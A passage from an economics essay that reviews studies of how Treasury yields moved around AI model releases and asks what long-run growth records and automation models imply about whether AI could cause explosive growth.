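They also used Metaculus forecasts of when someone will announce the first general AI system to separate good news from bad. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values for windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. The p-values are corrected for the number of bonds tested, because testing more maturities makes it more likely that one looks unusual by chance.

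| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

There is good evidence that yields fell around releases that forecasters took as good news, but weaker evidence that they stayed down for six weeks. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved forward by more, but this pattern was not statistically significant in the longer window.

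Yields did not rise around the bad news, which is odd if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. Most of these changes occurred in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters later put the probability above 95 percent and had little room to raise it.

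The result holds when any one release date is left out, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, might cause concern because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier and investors were rushing into safe bonds.

The timing is harder to explain, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts sometimes had early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But a few testers with a week's early access could hardly have moved the Treasury market two or three weeks before a release.

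The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates. Faster growth has opposing effects on share prices, which could have cancelled out. Even so, it is strange that AI news had a clearer effect on government bonds than on Nvidia's shares.

### What the basic model infers from the falls

To infer changes in beliefs from the falls, Andrews and Farboodi used the inflation-linked yields that investors can lock in today for loans starting ten years from now. In their version of the basic model, all of these yields shift equally when expected growth changes or when the yearly chance of an extreme outcome changes, meaning either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs more money. A change in uncertainty affects the most distant yields most. They found that yields fell uniformly by 0.098 percentage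 points per release, with almost no additional change at longer horizons.

If lower growth expectations caused the whole fall and θ is 2, investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.098 / 2, or 0.049 percentage points, at the average release. If beliefs about extreme outcomes caused the whole fall, investors cut their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Both may also have contributed.

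A lower perceived chance of extreme outcomes can't be the only reason bond prices rose, because ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones at long maturities. Extinction would make both kinds equally worthless, so a smaller chance of it should raise both prices by the same percentage. Investors may also have lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

Multiplied by 30 releases, the estimates imply large changes. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, most of the 2 percent that is normal for a rich country. With θ at 0.5, close to the average coefficient that Chow and colleagues found, it would have fallen by almost 6 points, more than the entire 2 percent. The other interpretation, that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, is just as hard to accept, because that chance must then have been at least 2.93 percent in 2022.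 The 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent at the end of that year, and in the basic model the chance of an extreme outcome, impatience and growth all add to the rate.

Part of the problem is that many daily changes in yields enter the total more than once. Thirty windows of 60 trading days contain 1,800 daily changes, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days. The main tests avoid this by estimating all the windows together in a regression, but the calculation of beliefs uses simple averages.

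### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, raised the same objection to the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. That version found that model releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, at a time when they averaged about 4.25 percent. Nearly all the models were closed, meaning their makers kept the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases.

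The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same directions, by 7 to 10 basis points. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero.

This makes the total more believable, but not the separate estimates for closed and open releases. If those estimates are right, the closed releases lowered the 30-year yield by 3.1 to 4.3 points and the open ones raised it by 2.5 to 3.5. It is hard to see why investors would react so strongly, and in opposite directions, to such similar technology. The rise around open releases is also less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in several of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend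 in yields.

The two papers' results differ on good news. In the broader sample, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it away. Neither a model's performance nor a Chinese origin explained the pattern. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, they still found falls around good news, but with weaker statistical significance. Researchers can divide fewer than 50 releases in many ways, and some divisions will show a difference by chance.

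### Shorter windows and the natural rate

A window of several weeks includes inflation reports, central bank meetings and many other events, so Christensen and Rudebusch prefer three-day windows. They argue that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to work out quickly what news means. They used 26 releases up to September 2025 and corrected the date of one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by seven weeks.

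The ten-year inflation-linked yield fell in these windows too, by an average of 1.29 basis points a day over 75 days, or almost 1 percentage point in total. It rose by a total of about 2.6 points on all the other days since January 2020. The fall is significant at the 10 percent level but not quite at the 5 percent level.

Christensen and Rudebusch then used four models of bond prices to separate r* from risk premiums, the extra returns that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Their measure of r* is the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. All four estimates have risen by about a percentage point or more since their lows in 2020 and 2021, but they fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in the AI windows. That is about a quarter to a third of the fall in the ten-year yield. The rest must have come from changes in risk premiums or in the rates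 investors expected over the next few years.

If AI raised r* in this period, it did so on days without a big release. Christensen and Rudebusch accept that this is possible, since investors may learn more about AI from company earnings calls, rumors and gradual adoption than from a product launch. On an earnings call, for example, a company may announce plans to borrow another $50 billion for data centers, which would push interest rates up.

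### Does faster growth make government debt safer?

The basic model treats a Treasury bond as perfectly safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) drop that assumption in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. A government ultimately repays its debt from primary surpluses, the money left over from taxes after all spending except interest. According to rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Spending changes less because the cost of Medicare depends on how many people turn 65, and existing pensions rise with prices instead of wages. So if growth speeds up, revenue rises much more than spending.

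Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, after allowing for the higher real interest rates that faster growth would bring. If investors took full account of this gain, nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although a later passage in the article implies 101. A fall of 10 basis points around a model release would then require only about 0.01 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth.

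Greater uncertainty about growth would also help bondholders. In these calculations, one extra percentage point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108 percent, while one point less lowers it by 87 percent. Because the gain is larger than the loss, Treasury yields could fall when investors become less sure what AI will do, even if their average forecast stays the same.

These figures depend heavily on the distant future. Under official projections, primary deficits over the next 30 years have a present value of $12.5 trillion, so the debt's entire market value of $32 trillion comes from surpluses that Kung, Lustig and Paron assume after 2055. Congress could also give away the extra revenue, and Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

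Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this effect in the price of insurance against US government default and found no strong pattern around releases. This is a weak test, because the argument does not depend on default. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute the fall in yields to lower expected inflation, a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and investors placing a higher value on safe assets they can sell easily.

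A more serious problem is that lower expected inflation cannot explain why inflation-linked yields fell. Christensen and Rudebusch note that a change in those premiums would not lower r* either. Safer government debt could explain some of the fall in yields, but probably not all of it.

### One fall, opposite conclusions

Good news about AI could also lower yields through workers' demand for safe assets, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or through extra saving by the winners, as in Caballero's. The table shows how differently these theories interpret the same fall of 10 basis points in long-term real yields. (The last row concerns nominal yields.)

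| Explanation | Expected growth | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, growth only, θ = 2 | Down 0.05 points | Nothing |
| Basic model, extreme outcomes only | No change | Yearly chance of extinction or limitless wealth down 0.1 points |
| Workers lose income | Up | Workers want more safe assets |
| Gains go to high savers | Up | Total saving rises |
| Government debt becomes safer | Up about 0.01 points | Investors demand less extra return on Treasury bonds |

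The same bond prices could result from investors becoming either more pessimistic or more optimistic about AI. An analyst who already knew the right model could infer investors' beliefs from yields, but yields alone do not show which model is right.

In Björkegren's comparison, yields rose on news of good open models. That is some evidence against the theory that AI news lowers yields by making government debt safer, because good open models also promise growth and so should lower yields too. The pattern fits somewhat better with theories in which yields depend on who gains from AI. A closed model might concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one lets many firms compete and pass on lower costs, so more savers could expect to be richer. Björkegren mentions this explanation as a possibility, along with the simpler one that open models lead more firms to borrow and invest. But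 the estimates for open models are too uncertain to tell these explanations apart.

If precautionary saving or cheaper production explained the falls, evidence might appear in saving rates or surveys of expected inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch looked for such evidence outside the bond market and found none for any of the explanations they considered.

### Why did yields rise in 2026?

These event studies end in 2025, and real yields have risen a good deal since. Long-term real yields averaged −0.31 percent in 2021, 0.85 percent in 2022, 1.87 percent in 2023, 2.16 percent in 2024 and 2.45 percent in 2025, according to *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* in FRED, the database where the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes official yields. The next table shows the rise during 2026, using FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant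 Maturity* for real yields and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* for nominal yields.

| Month in 2026 | 10-year real yield | 20-year nominal yield |
|---|---|---|
| June | 2.18% | 4.96% |
| July | 2.35% | 5.11% |
| August | 2.40% | 5.22% |
| September | 2.64% | 5.40% |
| October | 2.78% | 5.51% |

The ten-year nominal yield was 4.03 percent on February 23 (YCharts, *10 Year Treasury Rate*). By early December the official figure had reached 5.06 percent (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026). The 30-year nominal yield was 5.40 percent on December 3 (More, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, 2026).

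The ten-year real yield rose 0.6 percentage points between June and October. With θ at 1, the basic model predicts a rise of that size if investors went from seeing no chance of a decade of 30 percent growth to seeing a chance of about 6 percent. But several less dramatic causes could have produced the same rise.

One possible explanation for the rise in yields is oil, which still cost about $95 a barrel in early December after a conflict involving Iran had pushed up energy prices. Higher expected inflation alone would have raised only nominal yields, but real yields rose almost as much as nominal yields between June and October. Inflation can still raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it. On December 3, investors considered an increase in the Fed's policy rate the following week almost certain, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) on the German investor site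 Aktiencheck. But even if the Fed kept real short-term rates 2 percentage points higher for two years, the ten-year yield would rise by only about 0.4 points.

Another possible cause is how much companies are borrowing and spending. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, argued in May 2026 that AI investment was perhaps a bigger influence on bonds than the oil shock. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI spending over five years, and reported that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance expected the boom to raise the natural rate. According to Aktiencheck, the rating agency Fitch estimates that financially strong US companies outside the financial sector sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. These companies compete for savings with a government that is also borrowing heavily.

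In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (August 2026), two of the bank's economists think AI is pushing rates up for now, but they are more cautious about the size of the effect. Alisdair McKay notes that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Companies are building more data centers, but Americans are building fewer homes, partly because interest rates are already high. Cristina Arellano adds that the technology sector produces about 15 percent of US output but accounts for only 7 percent of consumption. Since the natural rate depends more on consumption growth than on output growth, growth in that sector may raise it less than the same growth elsewhere.

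The economist Dario Perkins, whom Dolan quotes, doubts that yields can stay high while wages make up a shrinking share of GDP, because that share has moved closely with estimates of r*. Perkins expects workers to regain some of their lost share. If they don't, he thinks yields probably won't stay permanently higher.

Even if AI investment caused most of the rise, this would not show that households expect transformative AI, because heavy corporate borrowing can raise interest rates without any consumption smoothing by households.

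Ordinary economic news can move yields about as much in a day as the average AI model release did over several weeks. On December 4, the ten-year yield fell by almost 9 basis points after a report that the US economy had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November, according to a second Aktiencheck article, also titled *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026).

### Would investors price an unprecedented change?

All of these interpretations assume that bond prices reflect what investors believe about AI. Markets can price in an event that has never happened in the data. Mexican interest rates, for example, reflected the possibility that the peso would fall before it did in 1976. But investors may have less reason to bet on transformative AI than on a falling peso, because they might be unable to spend their winnings afterwards or might not need them.

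A correct forecast of explosive growth might never affect interest rates if most investors don't believe it until the boom arrives. Suppose one hedge fund is certain that the boom will start in ten years. It can borrow Treasury bonds, sell them, and plan to buy them back more cheaply once yields have risen. But if yields rise only when the boom arrives, the fund collects its profit just as its owners become so rich that they hardly need it. The bet is therefore worth almost nothing to its holder the day before the boom. Nobody would pay much for it the day before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present.

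Defenders of market efficiency reply that the fund can profit before the boom, as long as other investors become convinced it is coming while money still matters. On December 3, according to More, three-month Treasury bills yielded 4.34 percent and 30-year bonds 5.40 percent. A fund that sold 30-year bonds and kept the proceeds in bills would lose about 1.1 percent a year while it waited. If long-term yields rose by 3 percentage points, roughly the effect of the baseline forecast in Chow and colleagues' nonlinear model, the bonds would lose about a third of their value. The bet would make money on average if the chance of such a rise were more than about 3 percent a year.

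The backward reasoning also only works if money loses nearly all its value. Many people who expect powerful AI soon think that property will survive it and that wealth may matter even more afterwards, so they have good reason to bet on it. Some have already made large profits on shares of AI companies and chipmakers, which rose as the technology improved and other investors noticed.

Those profits may also explain why few of them bet on interest rates. Shares in a successful AI company can multiply in value, while a bet against bonds gains much less and can lose a lot before yields rise. If the 30-year yield first fell by one percentage point, the bonds would gain about 16 percent, and a fund that had sold short five dollars of bonds for every dollar of its own would lose around 80 percent of its money. A fall of that size is possible, since the American ten-year real yield fell by more than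 4 percentage points between 2000 and 2012. And if yields tend to fall when AI companies release better models, the fund would lose money on news that supported its forecast.

Purchases of existing AI shares don't correct interest rates either, because whoever sells the shares receives the money and can put it into bonds. Rates rise if people consume more of their income or if companies use more of the available savings to build things.

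Other evidence also suggests that bond prices adjust slowly or incompletely. In a Bank of America survey that Reuters reported in May 2026, more than 60 percent of fund managers expected the 30-year Treasury yield to pass 6 percent within a year. Even from December's yield of 5.40 percent, a rise to 6 percent would cost a bondholder about 8 percent of the bond's price, more than a year's interest. Managers who firmly believed their forecast should have sold such bonds until the yield was much closer to 6 percent.

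The falls in yields around model releases are also hard to reconcile with market efficiency. Investors who use all available information should be surprised in both directions about equally often, but over three years the average release lowered yields. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1 percent. Investors who noticed the pattern could have bought such bonds before each expected release, although the labs rarely announced exact dates.

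The argument from market efficiency is stronger if change is gradual than if it is sudden. If AI progress becomes obvious over several years, investors can profit from seeing it early, and yields should start to rise well before growth does. If most savers won't be convinced until the boom arrives, a few well-informed funds have little reason to act and too little money to offset everyone else's saving. A low real rate is therefore better evidence of what most of the world's wealthy savers expect than of what the best-informed investors expect.

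## Does the growth record point to steady growth or to acceleration?

Bond prices can reveal what savers expect, but savers may be wrong about AI, so some researchers forecast growth from past growth instead. Their forecasts depend mostly on how far back they look. US income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since about 1870, and if that trend continues, future growth will be about as fast as past growth. But world output has grown faster and faster over the past 12,000 years, and extrapolating that trend gives infinite output within a lifetime.

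### Two percent a year for 150 years

US income per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year since about 1870. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts the average since 1820 at 1.7 percent. At 2 percent, income rises nearly 20-fold in 150 years. Americans adopted electricity, cars and computers in that time, but none of these led to a lasting increase in the growth rate.

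The economist Charles Jones showed in 1995 how well the US growth trend had held. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line missed actual 1987 income by only about 5 percent, despite the Depression and a world war.

If AI is another invention like electricity, the obvious forecast is that growth will continue at about 2 percent a year. Earlier inventions may have had a large effect even though the trend stayed steady. Without electricity and cars, growth might have faded as the gains from railways ran out.

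Economists also lack a simple explanation for why the trend has been so steady, so we can't say what would end it. Roodman points out that standard models produce constant growth because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Population growth, which can lead to more ideas, doesn't easily explain the steady trend, because US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while growth in income per person hardly changed.

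### The long acceleration

The trend can't have held for long before 1820, and growth must once have been much slower. If world output had always grown by 2 percent a year, output around AD 700 would have been just enough to feed one person.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) traced the acceleration using estimates of world population back to one million BC. The growth rates below come from those estimates.

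| Period | Population at start, millions | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 | 0.07 |
| 1600 to 1800 | 545 | 0.25 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 | 0.6 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1,625 | 0.9 |
| 1950 to 1990 | 2,516 | 1.9 |

Kremer explained the pattern with two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology raised the number of people instead of their incomes. It produced more food, and families had more surviving children until food per person was back where it started. Together, the assumptions imply that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

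Kremer tested this by regressing growth on population over 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth. The constant was close to zero, as the theory predicts.

### How a rising growth rate reaches infinity

Let y be output or population, and g its growth rate. The accelerating models assume

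g = s × y^b

where s is a constant and b measures how strongly growth responds to size. If b is 0, growth is constant. If b is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, doubling y doubles the growth rate. If b is 0.5, y has to quadruple to double it.

Since y grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate b × g. This means that 1/g falls by exactly b every year. It starts at 1 divided by the current growth rate, so it reaches zero after

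T = 1 / (b × current growth rate) years

Growth and output become infinite when 1/g reaches zero. If growth starts at 3 percent, 1/g starts at 33.3 and reaches zero after 33 years if b is 1, or after 67 years if b is 0.5. The table shows the path to that point.

| Growth rate | Years from now, b = 0.5 | Output, b = 0.5 | Years from now, b = 1 | Output, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
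| 6% | 33 | 4 times | 17 | 2 times |
| 10% | 47 | 11 times | 23 | 3.3 times |
| 30% | 60 | 100 times | 30 | 10 times |
| Infinite | 67 | Infinite | 33 | Infinite |

Half of the waiting time passes before growth doubles. Any value of b above zero eventually gives infinity, so Roodman argues that whether b is positive matters more than its exact size.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. They announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population on that day was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1 percent a year. Kremer's fitted line implies growth of more than 4 percent a year for a population of that size.

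### Projections for world output

Roodman applied the idea to output. The series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or an early invention can affect all later output. The best estimate of b was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulations starting from 2019 reached infinite output by 2047, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69.

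The date is less certain than these figures make it look. For output to become infinite in 28 years with b at 0.55, current growth must be about 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it grew by less than 4 percent a year. Roodman's model predicts growth from the level of output and does not separately account for recent growth. Using the actual rate in the formula moves the date to around 2070.

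The median date has also moved later, from 2031 when Roodman used data only up to 2000 to 2047 when he included 19 more years.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) described the past two million years as three eras, each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as a smooth curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. This model fitted the estimates with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2004.

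Hanson projected the next era by assuming that the doubling time would shrink by a factor similar to those in past transitions, which were about 246 in the first and 144 in the second. If the latest doubling time of 6.3 years shrank by the same factors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson expected such a transition within a century. Hanson (2000), a later version, gives the next doubling time in days.

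As a check, Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. Since then, growth has been slower than the model predicted. The model predicted that the industrial era would become dominant around 2020, so growth should have been speeding up toward 12 percent a year. Hanson put the doubling time in 2000 at roughly 15 years, but the next doubling took 19.

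### What an infinite forecast can mean

No economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must fail before the date it gives, but we don't know how long before. With b at 0.5, growth reaches 30 percent a year when output is 100 times today's. The equation could hold until then, or it could fail while growth is still 4 percent.

Roodman lists several things the equation leaves out. New technology takes time to spread, but the equation treats every improvement as instant. People would change how much they save and invest if growth became very fast. Production also uses up natural resources. When Roodman added this depletion to a related model, output rose steeply and then collapsed to almost nothing.

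Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign of instability. An economy in which growth feeds on itself tends to move away from a steady path, upward or downward. This reading is reasonable but much weaker than a forecast for 2047, because it includes neither a date nor a direction.

### How good is the ancient evidence?

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so researchers infer most of it from population. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, had income estimates only from 1820 onward. For earlier dates, DeLong assumed that the relationship between income and population growth seen from about 1850 to 1950 also held. Roodman used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for AD 1, 1000 and 1500 onward, and filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, income in Roodman's series falls between 1300 and 1400, although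 historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

The early part of these series is close to population estimates multiplied by a constant, because income per person changes very little then. Those estimates are uncertain, and Roodman used margins of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman also rely on many of the same population figures, so their studies are far from independent tests.

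Critics also worry that a few very early data points drive the results. This is a fair criticism of Hanson, whose account of the hunting era depends on two prehistoric estimates. One of them is a population of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman redid the calculation behind it and got 9.65 million. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that data on the hunting and early farming eras are poor.

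The criticism is weaker against the other two. When Kremer dropped everything before 200 BC, the coefficient barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.54. When Roodman raised or lowered the ancient figures in line with their margins of error, b stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date moved by only three or four years.

Kremer's close fit depends more on the most recent data points than on earlier ones. In the middle of the record, population size and growth are only loosely linked. From 1000 to 200 BC, world population grew by about 0.14 percent a year. Over the next 1,200 years, the population was larger but grew by only about 0.05 percent a year.

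Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argues that growth accelerated in a few jumps rather than smoothly, partly because radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming brought a distinct burst of growth in each region that adopted it. Roodman's tests of his own model support Garfinkel. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the futures the model generated from earlier data. Compared with the model's projections, output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low at every date since 1990. Random shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

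Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in jumps, and that all of the jumps may be behind us. But even if growth does come in jumps, another could still follow, as Hanson's projection shows. We would then have two past transitions to learn from instead of a continuous law, and two are too few to estimate how often jumps happen.

A deeper difficulty is that the world has only one history, and many different growth rules are compatible with it. Roodman's simulations all start from the same point in 10,000 BC, but growth explodes by 3000 BC in some and still has not done so by AD 5000 in others.

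Kremer found a partial way around this. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from each other for about 10,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The order fits the theory, although these places also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

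### When richer people had fewer children

Kremer described a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. The last step failed in the twentieth century because people had fewer children as they became richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, when the formula with b at 1 would have predicted an infinite population within 48 years. The growth rate has since fallen by more than half.

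Kremer anticipated this with a more general version of the theory, in which rising incomes eventually slow population growth, so that growth in technology can settle at a steady rate. In this version, the acceleration of the past 10,000 years is compatible with the steady trend of the past 150, because growth stopped accelerating when additional output began to raise incomes instead of supporting a larger population.

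AI could restore the feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas. Even if an economy can't use its output to produce more human researchers, it can build more computers, and these would lead to more ideas if AI running on them could do research. In a plain-language account for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman calls AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

The same account illustrates the feedback with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, investment adds 4 units to each input, which brings each to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output has grown 4-fold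 and then 9-fold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each time.

New ideas may be getting harder to find, which works against the loop. Roodman's technical paper measures this with a number, φ (phi). US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest that φ is about −3, which would mean that each time technology doubles, the same spending on research adds only about an eighth as much as before.

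In the paper's illustrative model, where output creates new workers as it did in Malthus's time, growth can still explode as long as φ is above −9. If the number of workers doesn't depend on output, the same condition requires φ to be above about −1.6. The estimate of −3 lies between these thresholds, so on these figures growth would explode in an economy that could build its workers but not in one with only human workers.

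I find this the best reason to think the long record is relevant to AI, because it explains why acceleration stopped and identifies what could restart it. AI systems already do some research, so the question is how much of the work they can take over. The thresholds are rough because they come from a model in which labor, capital and education each have a weight of 30 percent, and in which plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If a few tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back the rest. Economists study this possibility with models of automation.

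### Forecasts from the past century

Statisticians who forecast growth over 50 or 100 years mostly use data since 1900. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, studied income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They removed ups and downs lasting less than about 15 years and split what remained into two parts: a trend common to all countries, whose growth rate can drift over time, and each country's position relative to that trend.

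The table gives the model's forecasts of average annual growth in income per person. Under the model, each interval has a 67 percent chance of containing the actual growth rate.

| Forecast | 67% interval |
|---|---|
| United States, next 50 years | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| United States, next 100 years | 0.7% to 2.6% |
| World, next 100 years | 1.1% to 3.0% |

The median for the world is 2.0 percent a year. After a century, the average person would be 3 times as rich as today at the lower end of the interval and 19 times as rich at the upper end. The 90 percent intervals for individual countries over 50 years are typically about 5 percentage points wide.

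Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, combined a similar statistical method with a survey of experts. Their median forecast is that world output per person will grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that future growth is considerably more uncertain than earlier forecasts had implied.

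Average growth of 10 percent would be about seven standard deviations above the median on a bell curve with these figures, so it would be practically impossible. Under Roodman's model, an explosion is practically certain. We shouldn't take either probability literally, because each is only as reliable as the equation behind it, and we can't use a model fitted to a century without an explosion to estimate how likely one is.

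Even the width of the ordinary intervals depends partly on assumptions. Müller and colleagues had to choose a starting range for how far trend growth can drift, and they found that 118 years of data barely changed that range. When they allowed for more drift, the forecasts became more spread out and the median fell.

A forecaster who is unsure which model is right can give some weight to each. Roodman points out that adding even a little of the accelerating model to a conventional forecast greatly raises the chance of extreme outcomes. If we gave it a weight of 5 percent, the chance of an explosion this century would be about 5 percent, and almost all of that would come from our choice of weight, which we can't determine from the growth record.

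### Signs of an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for evidence that doesn't depend on ancient data. If cheap computing were about to set off runaway growth, several changes should appear first. People would spend a growing share of their money on information goods. Computers and software would make up more of the capital stock, and more of national income would go to the owners of capital. Productivity and wages would grow faster and faster.

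Most of these tests came out negative. The exceptions were capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock. Both had been rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus judged a singularity to be at least many decades away.

Newer data strengthen the two positive signs. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the International Business Times reported in December. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied are likely to invest about five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2022, much of it in computing.

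The other signs have changed less. The technology sector's share of US consumption is still only 7 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and productivity growth, the most important test, is still ordinary. This combination is equally consistent with the early stages of an acceleration and with an investment boom that fades, as the one in the late 1990s did.

### Growth in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1 percent over the three months, according to a revised estimate that Axios reported on November 25. The economy grew faster in several quarters of the late 1990s. Part of the latest growth came from data center construction and other AI investment, which adds to output whether or not AI later makes workers more productive.

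Output per hour is a better guide to that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. This growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years and slower than in the boom of the late 1990s.

Both figures are within the historical range, but an accelerating economy could produce them too. If growth is now 3 percent and b is 0.5, growth will be only about 3.5 percent in ten years, even though the formula gives infinite output in 67 years. US growth often changes by more than half a percentage point from one quarter to the next, so a decade of data might not be enough to distinguish this path from steady growth. A jump like the ones Hanson describes would be even harder to foresee, because growth would stay near its old rate until the new era began. So although ordinary growth in 2026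 is good evidence that an explosion has not started, it is weak evidence about whether one will start later.

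## Do economic models and expert forecasts escape the limits of past data?

The growth record is compatible with both steady and explosive growth, so many economists start instead from a model of how AI changes production. Such a model can describe an economy that has never existed, in which machines do most of the work. But it needs estimates of things like how easily automated work can replace human work, and economists take most of these from past data. Experts who forecast without a formal model also rely heavily on past growth.

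### Tasks and bottlenecks

Economists usually model automation by dividing production into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying bricks. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they take over more tasks.

The effect on total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (not the σ in Chow and colleagues' papers). If automated tasks become 1 percent cheaper relative to other tasks, their relative use rises by σ percent. When σ is below 1, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so automated tasks' share of spending falls as they get cheaper.

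Suppose there are two equally important groups of tasks. Machines do the first group and produce A, while people do the second and produce B. Total output is

Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

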